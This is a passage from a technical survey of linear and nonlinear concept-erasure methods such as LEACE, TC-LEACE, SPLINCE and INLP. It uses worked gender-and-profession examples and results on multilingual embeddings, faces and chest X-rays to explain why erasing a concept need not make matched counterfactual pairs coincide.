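### Matched documents in different languages

Erasure can look much more powerful when it is measured by which vectors are nearest to each other. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) studied document embeddings, where the language or source of a text can outweigh its subject. One experiment used summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they kept 1,024 cases summarised in both, added 1,760 summaries without a partner, and fitted LEACE on the whole collection with language as the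 concept. They then measured Recall@1, which is how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the summary of the same case in the other language.

With E5-large, a multilingual embedding model, erasing language raised the share of summaries correctly matched to their partners in the other language from 17.5% to 82.6% for German and Italian, and from 30.0% to 85.2% for German and French. For French and Italian, the share was already 83.1% and rose to 98.3%. MiniLM, a small model, gained much less in absolute terms, going from 0.3% to 2.3% for German and Italian. Erasing the source of a text instead of its language also helped. E5-large improved from 20.9% to 38.1% at matching Wikipedia's summaries of US Supreme Court cases with those of the legal publisher LexisNexis.

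Recall@1 depends only on rank, so these gains don't show that matched documents became nearly identical. Suppose a German summary is 5 away from its Italian partner and 4.5 away from a German summary of another case. If erasure removes a shared language shift of length 3, the partner may end up 4 away while the other German summary stays at 4.5. The partner is now the nearest neighbour, though it is only 20% closer. With thousands of documents in each language, a moderate shared shift can rank many wrong documents above the right one, and removing the shift moves them all below it.

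Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of contributions from the document's content, its known language or source, unobserved influences, and noise. LEACE removes the contribution of language, which is the same for every document in that language. The unobserved influences and the noise remain, and these can differ between two summaries of one case.

Erasure helped most where one direction dominated the original embeddings. Across the collections of matched documents, the improvement in Recall@1 correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. For the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. Gender probably affects a biography's embedding less than language affects embeddings in a multilingual collection, so gains this large from erasing gender would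 be surprising.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On 28 standard tasks of matching sentences with their translations, more than half the scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the source of English news articles did not help either, perhaps because dozens of outlets had only a handful of articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which erasing language gave mixed results for multilingual search.

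### The evidence on gender

No published study appears to have applied LEACE to texts that differ only in gender and reported the distances between their vectors before and after. The closest evidence is about single words.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, took pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman" from three sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText) and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The main direction of variation in these differences accounts for about 48% of the total variation, the top five directions together for nearly 80%, and the top ten for over 93%.

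Kresin and colleagues take this as evidence that gender bias occupies few dimensions. One dimension is enough for their measure of direct bias, which is how far words that should be neutral extend along the gender direction. Removing the first direction brought that measure close to zero in all three sets. The same figures look less encouraging for pairs. Their formula uses the pair differences without first subtracting the average. If they computed the 48% that way, no single direction can hold a larger share of the total squared distance within pairs. Erasing the first direction with an orthogonal projection would leave 52% of the squared distance, so the typical distance within a pair (the root mean square) would fall by about 28%. Erasing the average pair difference instead could not reduce it by more. Removing all ten directions would reduce the typical distance by about 74%, but each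 further direction removed also distorted the rest of the word vectors.

Word pairs are a rough guide to sentence pairs. "King" and "queen" differ in usage as well as in gender, so varied word pairs may have larger deviations than sentence pairs in which "he" always becomes "she". But a sentence gives the network more chances to respond to gender in ways that depend on context, for instance by representing "she" differently next to "surgeon" than next to "nurse".

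*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) comes a little closer to sentences by averaging the vector of each word in nine gendered pairs over 6,000 contexts in several recent language models. In most of the models, the first principal component of the differences between paired words mainly captured gender, but Mistral-7B seemed to need two components. Erasing one direction would leave part of such a two-dimensional difference in place. Averaging also tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to a pair in a single sentence, which is what matters most here, so the averages can look regular even when the individual pairs do not.

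*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, probes could still identify gender with 96.3% accuracy from GloVe vectors and 98.6% accuracy from the Bias in Bios biographies. Linear guardedness does not rule this out, because it covers only linear probes. The biographies are not matched pairs, so a probe can use anything that tends to differ between men's and women's biographies. But if a probe reached 98.6% accuracy on matched pairs, at most 2.8% of the pairs could have identical vectors, because a probe gives identical vectors the same label and so gets one member of the pair wrong. The remaining pairs would have to differ at least slightly, but the probe's accuracy would not show by how much.

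## What happens when gender is correlated with profession?

An eraser fitted on unpaired texts can leave even the average difference between paired inputs in place. LEACE removes that average when fitted on matched pairs, but researchers usually fit it on texts such as biographies labelled by gender, which differ in more than gender. In Bias in Bios, for example, most surgeons are men, so the difference between the mean vectors for men and women partly reflects profession. LEACE makes those means equal by removing this mixture of gender and profession, which is not the same as the difference between "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon".

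### The composition effect

Take all the men's biographies in a dataset and imagine swapping the gender in each one while keeping everything else. The result is a set of texts about women that have the men's mix of professions. The difference between the group means then splits into two parts:

men's mean − women's mean = (men's mean − swapped mean) + (swapped mean − women's mean).

The first bracket is the average pair difference, *m*. The second compares two sets of texts that are both about women but have different mixes of professions, colleges, hobbies and so on. This is the composition effect, *c*, and so *δ* = *m* + *c*. (Starting from the women's biographies can give a slightly different split, if changing the gender shifts the vector more in some professions than in others.)

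LEACE moves every vector along *δ*, by a distance that the function *k* determines. It therefore turns the average pair difference into

*m* − *k*(*m*)*δ* = (1 − *k*(*m*))*m* − *k*(*m*)*c*.

With matched pairs there is no composition effect, so *k*(*m*) is 1 and erasure removes the shared difference completely. With ordinary data, it does so only if *c* lies along the same line as *m*. Otherwise, every pair keeps a shared difference in addition to its own deviation.

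### Doctors and nurses

Suppose a network represents each person as (*g*, *t*), where *g* is +1 for men and −1 for women, and *t* is +1 for doctors and −1 for nurses. Half the people are men. Doctors make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

The men's mean is (1, 0.6) and the women's mean is (−1, −0.6), so *δ* is (2, 1.2). Changing a person's gender but not their job shifts the vector by (2, 0), which is the average pair difference. The remaining (0, 1.2) is the composition effect.

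Both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The vector *δ* = (2, 1.2) is therefore twice the first column of the covariance matrix Σ, so Σ⁻¹*δ* = (2, 0) and *k*(*g*, *t*) = *g*/2. LEACE subtracts (*g*/2)*δ* from each vector, which sends (*g*, *t*) to (0, *t* − 0.6*g*).

| Person | Share of everyone | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
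| Female doctor | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Female nurse | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

Both groups now have a mean of (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender. But the two doctors, who were 2 apart, are still 1.2 apart, and so are the two nurses. The difference has moved from the gender axis to the profession axis. Before erasure, men were on average further towards the doctor end than women because a larger share of them were doctors, but now each man is further towards the nurse end than the woman with the same job.

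Men are more often doctors, so LEACE can give both groups the same average on the remaining axis only by moving every man down and every woman up. Within each profession, all the women are then above all the men. A nonlinear classifier could identify gender without being given the profession, because the four combinations of gender and profession have four different values.

If LEACE had been fitted on matched pairs, it would have mapped (*g*, *t*) to (0, *t*) and made the two inputs in every pair identical, because all the pairs differ by exactly (2, 0). The entire distance of 1.2 therefore comes from the correlation between gender and profession. It would be 1.6 if 90% of men and 10% of women were doctors, and zero if the same share of men and women were doctors. An orthogonal projection along *δ* would also leave the inputs in each pair 1.03 apart, so the oblique projection is not the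 cause of the separation.

All this assumes a surface swap, which changes gender and keeps the job. With propagated changes, some male doctors would become female nurses. If the new women had the same mix of jobs as the real ones, the average pair difference would be the full (2, 1.2), and LEACE would remove it. Individual pairs would still differ after erasure, by 1.2 where the job stayed the same and by 0.8 where a doctor became a nurse.

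### Evidence from biographies

*LEACE* fitted its eraser on ordinary Bias in Bios biographies, and its results suggest that gender remained readable within professions. A profession classifier recognised men's and women's true professions at different rates. Erasure reduced that gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. Accuracy barely changed, at 79.3% before erasure, 77.3% after it and 78.1% after refitting.

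The classifier tended to favour women in professions with many women both before erasure (correlation 0.867) and, less strongly, after it (0.392), so the sign did not reverse as it did in the example. One possible reason is that the data cover twenty-eight professions. The share of men who work in any one of them differs from the share of women who do by far less than 60 percentage points, so the handicap can be much smaller. The biographies are also not matched pairs, so the classifier can respond to other differences between men and women in the same job.

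### Erasing only the difference within professions

We could instead remove only the difference between men and women in the same profession, leaving the composition effect in place. In the example, this means setting the first coordinate to zero. Both doctors land on (0, 1) and both nurses on (0, −1), so every pair coincides. But the men's mean is now (0, 0.6) and the women's is (0, −0.6), and guessing that doctors are men and nurses are women is right 80% of the time.

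An eraser cannot hide a concept completely and also keep intact other content that reveals it, as Simai and colleagues note. He and colleagues prove a precise version of this for linear erasers, and name the two ways someone could learn gender from an erased vector. Imputation is inferring gender from the profession, such as guessing that a doctor is a man. Anyone who knows the profession can do this, even without seeing the vector. Conditional leakage is whatever the vector reveals about gender among people who have the same profession.

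They study medical embeddings that a hospital shares so that others can train a classifier for one diagnosis. Preventing imputation achieves little here, because the diagnosis the hospital chose to share already makes imputation possible. Someone who wants hiring software to ignore gender might disagree about imputation, but would still care about conditional leakage, because it lets the software treat a man and a woman in the same job differently.

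### Why the two goals conflict

The theorem says that if gender and profession are associated, an erased representation cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

- men and women have equal means overall;
- men and women have equal means within each profession;
- doctors and nurses have different means.

Suppose a linear score averages *h*₁ for doctors and *h*₀ for nurses, and these averages are the same for men and women. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women are doctors, the men's average score exceeds the women's by 0.6(*h*₁ − *h*₀). If men and women have the same average score overall, this difference is zero, so *h*₁ equals *h*₀ and doctors and nurses also have the same average score.

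Suppose a linear score separates doctors from nurses by *d* among both men and women. For men and women to have the same overall mean, men in each profession must score 0.6*d* lower than women in that profession. In the example *d* is 2, so the gap is 1.2. Another eraser that equalised the group means could shrink this gap only by also bringing doctors and nurses closer together, unless it separated the professions by different amounts for men and women.

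He and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear erasers that make the erased vector statistically independent of gender. If a score computed from such a vector is unrelated to gender within each profession, it must also be unrelated to profession.

Conditional leakage can remain after LEACE even when gender and profession are not associated. If changing the gender shifts doctors in one direction and nurses in another, there are two directions to remove, but LEACE removes only one when the concept has two values.

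### Measuring leakage within a profession

The usual tests can miss conditional leakage. A fully trained linear probe always performs at chance on the data used to fit LEACE. Some auditors instead test whether a classifier can predict gender from the vectors better than from profession alone. If it can't, they conclude that the vectors add no information about gender beyond profession. This can also mislead, because an eraser may lower the classifier's overall score by making profession harder to read, yet leave plenty of information about gender within each profession.

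He and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. For gender, AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional AUROC compares men only with women in the same profession and averages the results across professions, giving more weight to professions with more man–woman pairs.

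After LEACE, the conditional AUROC for the doctors and nurses is 1, because a score that is higher for lower values ranks every man above every woman in the same job. If the eraser removes only the difference within professions, conditional AUROC is 0.5 and ordinary AUROC is 0.8, all of it from imputation. This is the highest ordinary AUROC that profession alone can give, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. It equals 0.5 plus half the association, here 0.5 + 0.6/2. An ordinary AUROC above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but one below it does not rule leakage out.

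Conditional AUROC still compares groups rather than matched pairs, so it shows whether men and women in the same profession can be told apart, but not the distance between the two vectors in a pair. A high value may also come from other attributes that differ by gender within a profession, such as medical specialty.

### Task-conditional LEACE

TC-LEACE, the eraser proposed by He and colleagues, equalises the men's and women's means within each profession using the smallest average edit that does so. To fit it, a researcher computes the covariance between the vectors and gender separately for doctors and for nurses. TC-LEACE then follows the same steps as LEACE but projects out both resulting directions. Fitting requires gender and profession labels, but the fitted formula is the same for every vector and needs neither.

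In the example, both directions are the gender axis, and TC-LEACE maps (*g*, *t*) to (0.6*t*, *t*). Both doctors move to (0.6, 1) and both nurses to (−0.6, −1). The first coordinate becomes 0.6*t* instead of zero because 0.6*t* is the best linear prediction of *g* from profession, and keeping it makes the edit smaller.

The pairs coincide because gender and profession are the only attributes in the example and gender shifts everyone by the same amount. In real biographies, male and female doctors may also differ in specialty, age or the hospitals where they work. TC-LEACE would then remove a mixture of gender and these other attributes, so a composition effect would reappear within the profession. The deviations specific to each pair would also mostly remain, as they do under LEACE.

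### Tests on faces

He and colleagues tested how often conditional leakage survives LEACE on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for forty attributes. They used embeddings from four widely used image networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to hide. The strongest association was between smiling and high cheekbones, at 0.684, compared with 0.6 on the same scale for the doctors and nurses. Few of the pairs had gender as the hidden attribute, so the results mostly concern features such as earrings and hair colour.

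After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. The best classifiers, which could be nonlinear and knew the task label, reached an average conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the network. By that measure, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage.

Most of this leakage is nonlinear, so LEACE isn't guaranteed to remove it. The part that follows from the theorem is smaller. With CLIP embeddings, a linear classifier given the task label had a conditional AUROC of 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

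LEACE also made the task harder for linear classifiers. In the example of doctors and nurses, male doctors and female nurses make up 80% of the people. LEACE reduces the distance between these two groups on the profession axis from 2 to 0.8, which makes their professions harder to tell apart. It increases the distance between female doctors and male nurses from 2 to 3.2, but they are less common. On CelebA, 76% to 80% of the loss in task performance came from comparisons between examples that differed in both attributes. He and colleagues could predict this part of the loss accurately before erasing anything, from how well a linear classifier performed within each group.

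TC-LEACE roughly halved that part of the loss, from 0.011–0.014 to 0.0044–0.0069 in AUROC, and slightly reduced conditional leakage. After correction for the number of tests, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had chosen in advance. As theory predicts, the improvement was concentrated among strongly associated attributes, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

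### Tests on chest X-rays

The stronger evidence comes from 19,237 chest X-rays taken at a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, an association of 0.77. The imputation ceiling was 0.886. He and colleagues obtained the following AUROCs with embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

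| What the classifier predicts | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would pass both of the usual audits. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the data used to fit it, and the best attempt to infer the tube from the embedding alone scored 0.804, which is below the ceiling. Yet the embeddings still distinguished treated from untreated patients with the same diagnosis, with a conditional AUROC of 0.771. TC-LEACE left about the same conditional leakage but avoided 76% of the damage to the linear pneumothorax classifier. TC-LEACE would look leakier in an audit based only on the first row, because it is designed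 to keep the link between tubes and diagnosis.

On new patients, TC-LEACE did not reduce conditional leakage to chance even for linear classifiers, which scored 0.624, compared with 0.606 after LEACE. This was partly because only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which made the fitted direction for that group imprecise. When the researchers fitted and tested each eraser on the same embeddings, linear classifiers scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnostic groups after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. This comparison isolates the leakage that LEACE leaves by design, which is modest. Nonlinear classifiers did considerably better against both erasers.

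A third method, proposed for medical embeddings, made conditional leakage worse than no erasure at all. It subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the hidden attribute predicts. With two groups, this amounts to subtracting each group's own mean, as the version of LEACE that uses labels also does. Across three image networks, the method raised a neural-network classifier's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original embeddings.

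In a variation on the doctors and nurses example, the network records only profession, so a male and a female doctor both have the value 1. The men's mean is 0.6 and the women's is −0.6. Subtracting each group's mean moves the male doctor to 0.4 and the female doctor to 1.6. Erasure has created a gender difference of 1.2 between two representations that were identical. LEACE without labels can't do this, because it maps identical vectors to the same output.

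### SPLINCE

Another way to handle correlated attributes is to explicitly preserve information about the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an eraser that gives the two groups equal means while keeping the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label exactly the same. Among the linear erasers that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest edit.

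For the doctors and nurses, the covariance between the vectors and profession is (0.6, 1). LEACE shrinks it to (0, 0.64). SPLINCE must leave (0.6, 1) unchanged and send the direction between the group means, (1, 0.6), to zero. In two dimensions these requirements determine the eraser completely:

(*g*, *t*) → (*t* − 0.6*g*)/0.64 × (0.6, 1).

Erasure moves the male doctor to about (0.38, 0.63) and the female doctor to (1.5, 2.5). They are now 2.19 apart, up from 2 before erasure, and the same is true of the two nurses.

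This follows from the handicap, because SPLINCE restores the covariance with profession by stretching the axis that LEACE leaves, which also stretches the gap within each pair. If the association in this example were weaker than about 0.58 (79% of men and 21% of women being doctors), the pairs would end up closer than they began, though still not as close as under LEACE. A real representation has many more dimensions, so how far SPLINCE would move actual pairs has to be measured.

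In the example, both erasers keep only *t* − 0.6*g*, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights will make the same predictions from either output. Holstege and colleagues proved this more generally. In tests by He and colleagues, linear classifiers retrained on the X-ray embeddings differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC between the two methods. SPLINCE can still help when a classifier is not retrained or when its training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier erasers on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests how models link pronouns to occupations.

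### Erasers that rely on probes

Correlated attributes were already a known problem for an older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* introduced in 2020. INLP trains a linear probe to predict gender, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats until new probes fail.

In the doctor and nurse example, the first probe would ideally use only the gender axis. Projecting out that axis moves everyone to (0, *t*), which makes the two members of each pair identical. But a second probe can still predict gender from profession with 80% accuracy, so INLP projects out the profession axis too. That moves everyone to (0, 0), so the pairs remain identical but doctors can no longer be distinguished from nurses.

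In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that even the first step, training a probe to predict gender, can produce a probe that also uses profession, even if one feature predicts gender perfectly. This happens when the probe maximises the margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest points, and the people nearest the boundary fit the usual association between gender and profession. Giving profession some weight then moves the boundary further from those people.

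For example, suppose that male nurses and female doctors have gender coordinates of 2 and −2, while male doctors and female nurses stay at 1 and −1. Male doctors and female nurses are now nearest the boundary, and the probe with the widest margin weights gender twice as heavily as profession. Projecting out that probe's direction reduces the distance between the two doctors from 3 to 1.34. The one remaining axis mixes gender and profession, and later projections cannot separate them.

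Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept being erased. They trained each of these "clean" classifiers on examples with a single value of the concept, so a good eraser should not have changed its accuracy. One classifier detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and INLP removed the author's gender. Whenever mentions and gender were correlated, accuracy eventually fell below 60%, where 50% is chance. The accuracy of another classifier, which detected contradictions between sentences, fell to chance when INLP removed information about whether negation words were present.

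Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial text where the researchers could edit the concept directly, a classifier that had not used the concept began to use it after several projections. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points as its accuracy began to drop. These results also undermine amnesic probing, because accuracy fell even though the classifiers had not used the concept before the projections.

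In an online discussion, Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP paper, agreed that the method relies on correlations and does not identify what gender causes in a representation, which he said his group's earlier work had already acknowledged. He also agreed that cases can be constructed where INLP finds the wrong directions, but said that "the methods are effective in practice" and that researchers can test how robust a result is. These two positions are compatible where correlations are weak, since Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grew faster as the correlation rose.

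LEACE avoids the fault that Kumar and colleagues identified, because it computes its direction from means and covariances without training a probe. When *LEACE* repeated the amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech, INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed only 17. But estimating the difference between group means more accurately does not separate out the composition effect, which is part of that difference. Kumar and colleagues suggested instead training classifiers on counterfactual pairs, with a penalty for representing the two members of a pair differently. Profession is the same within each pair, so there is no composition effect, but the method depends on the quality of the pairs.

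## Would removing every trace of gender force the two representations together?

An eraser can remove every trace of gender and still give the two members of every matched pair different representations, because removing gender information only requires the vectors for men and women to match as groups. The linear erasers described so far give the two groups the same mean vector, but a nonlinear probe can often still recover gender. Removing every trace requires statistical independence, the strongest condition an eraser can meet, which means that the erased vectors have the same distribution among men as among women. No classifier can then use a vector to improve its guess about gender.

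### Independence and coincidence come apart

The network from earlier represents each person's gender and profession as (*g*, *t*). This time half the men and half the women are doctors, so profession doesn't predict gender. One eraser multiplies the two coordinates, and another keeps only the profession.

| Person | Before | Product, *g* × *t* | Profession, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
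| Female doctor | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The product is 1 for half the men (the doctors) and half the women (the nurses), so someone who sees a 1 has only a 50% chance of guessing the gender correctly. Yet the male and female doctors have opposite values, and so do the male and female nurses. Knowing the product alone doesn't help anyone guess the gender or the profession, but anyone who also knows one of them can work out the other.

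Keeping just the profession makes the two representations in every pair identical, but it hides gender only if men and women are equally likely to have each profession. In the earlier example, 80% of men and 20% of women are doctors, so profession is a strong clue to gender.

If an eraser maps both inputs in every pair to the same vector, its output can depend only on attributes that the swap leaves unchanged. If those attributes are jointly independent of gender, the output is too. This is always true in a dataset made up of complete matched pairs, because each man's erased vector is identical to that of his female counterpart. It is not true of ordinary biographies, because profession stays the same after the swap and correlates with gender. Even then, the output could be independent of gender if the eraser kept only the unchanged attributes that are unrelated to gender.

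With the 80–20 split, an eraser that hides gender completely must either discard everything or separate at least some of the pairs. If all the pairs coincide, the output depends only on profession, and any output that differs between doctors and nurses gives a clue to gender. The product hides gender because it is 1 for the 80% of men who are doctors and the 80% of women who are nurses, but it separates the pairs because changing only a person's gender changes its value.

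### Counterfactual invariance

Researchers who study robust classifiers call the pairwise property counterfactual invariance. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a model as counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute never changes the model's output. Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that researchers could check without pairs. The consequence depends on how the data arose.

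In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the film's genre should not matter. The rating and the genre both shape the text. An invariant model's output must then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. In another example, a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, and its sentiment should not matter. Here the text influences the label. If a common cause links sentiment to helpfulness, such as the kind of product, the output must be independent of sentiment overall. (If the link instead comes from how reviews entered the dataset, the condition can again apply only among reviews with the same label.)

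Biographies resemble the film reviews because a person's profession and gender both shape the text. If so, a profession classifier that treats matched pairs alike should have outputs that are independent of gender within each profession, but not necessarily overall. Most nonlinear erasers are designed to produce overall independence.

Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the condition doesn't fit the data. They trained BERT on clothing reviews with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions, then checked whether editing the reviews changed its predictions. In one test, they planted an artificial attribute by altering common words such as "the". With the matching penalty, editing that attribute changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews. With the mismatched penalty, the rate never fell below 2.8%, and making that penalty strong badly damaged accuracy. In a more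 natural test, the model predicted whether a product carried a "Clothing" tag, and the edits swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty, which in this test pushed for overall independence, made the model more sensitive to the edits.

Even the right condition is only necessary, not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often the two members of a pair receive the same output. Their argument starts from a yes-or-no output, for which there are only four kinds of person: those who would get a yes either way, those who would get a no either way, those who would get a yes only as a man, and those who would get a yes only as a woman. If half the men and half the women get a yes, everyone could belong to the first two kinds, so that all pairs agree. But everyone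 could equally belong to the last two, half to each, so that no pairs agree. The unpaired data would look the same. (If 90% of each group got a yes, at least 80% of pairs would have to agree, but only because the output hardly varies.)

Fawkes and Evans also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function must ignore everything that the attribute affects. If gender affects every variable, only a constant function is invariant. A fixed word swap is an exception because it gives each "he" sentence exactly one "she" counterpart, whereas in a typical model of this kind, chance can pair any version of an input with any counterpart.

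### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

A dispute in fairness research concerns the same gap. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Demographic parity is an older, simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two are roughly equivalent.

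They proved one direction under the assumption that people's hidden background traits are independent of the protected attribute. This matches the condition above, under which representations that coincide must also be independent of gender. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies parity, so a real gap between men's and women's admission rates would rule out counterfactual fairness. This holds even if the gap disappears within departments, because this counterfactual lets the choice of department change along with sex.

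The argument that parity implies counterfactual fairness depends on choosing a causal model to fit the predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter took a predictor that satisfies parity, treated its output as the person's hidden trait, and adopted a causal model in which gender has no effect on that trait. The predictor is counterfactually fair in that model by construction. They acknowledged that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has already specified the causal model.

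Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that calling a quantity a hidden trait does not make it one. Silva, a co-author of the 2017 paper, gave a simple counterexample. Take a test score that follows a bell curve in each group, and standardise it within the groups:

output = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The output then has the same distribution among men and women, so parity holds. Whether one person would get the same output as a man and as a woman depends on *ρ*, the correlation between their two possible scores. The mean squared difference between the two outputs is 2(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 1, the outputs are always equal. If it is 0, they are as far apart on average as the outputs of two people chosen at random, and if it is −1, they are always opposite, like the product *g* × *t*. We cannot estimate *ρ* from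 records of people, because each person has only one of the two scores. An experiment that assigned gender at random would have the same problem.

Under strong assumptions, parity can imply counterfactual fairness. Silva shows that this holds for a linear output if gender adds the same amount to everyone's score. Similarly, if every pair of vectors differs by the same shift, LEACE fitted on the pairs makes the two vectors in each pair identical. Researchers are still looking for weaker assumptions that would let them determine counterfactuals from ordinary data, as in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026).

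Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, showed that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to different group fairness conditions under different causal structures. Suppose a model predicts reoffending, and race affects whether police and courts pursue a crime but not whether someone commits it. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. Under other structures, the equivalent condition can be that predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome.

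These equivalences assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel. The product *g* × *t* violates this assumption, because changing gender raises the output for half of people and lowers it for the rest. Such an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence in nature, but an eraser comes from a procedure that searches for independence, and cancellation is one way to achieve it. Silva makes a similar point about predictors built to satisfy parity.

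A researcher with matched pairs of texts can directly measure how the two versions differ, which Silva's analyst could never observe in people. But an eraser fitted only on unpaired biographies lacks this information, and making its output independent of gender is not enough to provide it.

### The limits of perfect erasure

How much can an eraser keep if it must remove gender completely? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) answers this with information theory. The analysis assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that men and women never share one, so the original representation always reveals gender. Perfect erasure is possible whenever there are more possible representations than values of the concept, which real embeddings easily satisfy. The information that survives is at most

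*H*(*X* | gender),

the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the representation *X* once gender is known.

With equal numbers of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses, it takes two bits to identify someone's representation. One of those bits is gender, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one. An eraser that outputs only the profession keeps one bit, and so does an eraser that outputs only the product *g* × *t*. The two are equally good by the number of bits they keep, but the first makes every pair identical while the second separates every pair.

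The limit can be reached only if the men's and women's distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that both groups have the same number of possible representations and the same list of probabilities, though the probabilities may belong to different representations. The optimal eraser then pairs each of the men's representations with an equally probable one of the women's and sends both to the same output. No two representations from the same group share an output, so someone who knew the person's gender could recover the original representation exactly from the output.

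This matching depends on probability, not content. With the 80–20 split, male doctors make up 80% of the men and female nurses 80% of the women, so the optimal eraser sends male doctors and female nurses to the same output. It keeps 0.72 bits, the most that perfect erasure allows, but gives different outputs to any two inputs that differ only in gender. An eraser that gave such inputs the same output would have to lose all 0.72 bits to hide gender.

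If all the representations in a group are equally probable, any one-to-one matching between the two groups is enough to remove every trace of gender. With 28 equally common professions and no other information, there would be about 3 × 10²⁹ possible matchings, and only one of them would pair each man with the woman who has the same job.

In a continuous space, infinitely many erasers can remove every trace of gender. Suppose one of them gives both groups the same bell-shaped distribution, equally spread in every direction, and makes every pair coincide. If we then rotate only the women's vectors about the centre, the two distributions still match, but the pairs no longer coincide. In two dimensions, a half-turn sends each woman's vector to the opposite side of the centre. To do this, an eraser must recognise which vectors are women's, and nonlinear probes can often do that almost perfectly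 on unerased text. Saillenfest observes that each of these optimal erasers implies its own pairing of men's and women's representations. MUtE chooses among them by assuming that gender acts roughly as a fixed shift.

Real groups rarely have perfectly matching probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* handles this by choosing a common output distribution and sending each input to a random output, with the chances set so that both groups end up with that distribution. These "perfect erasure functions" still hide gender completely if the estimated distributions are right, but they keep less information than the limit allows because different inputs can now share an output. An eraser that is allowed to leak some gender information can keep more than the limit, but each extra bit it keeps reveals at least one more bit about gender.

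In practice, the guarantee is only approximate because the distribution of high-dimensional vectors is hard to estimate. When applied to gender in GloVe vectors, the paper's method left less information about gender than LEACE or the nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM did. The method does not require knowing which vectors belong together.

### How nonlinear erasers pursue independence

The best-known nonlinear erasers are trained to make representations independent of gender. None of the training objectives described here has a term for matched pairs, but they differ in how much they constrain where the members of a pair end up.

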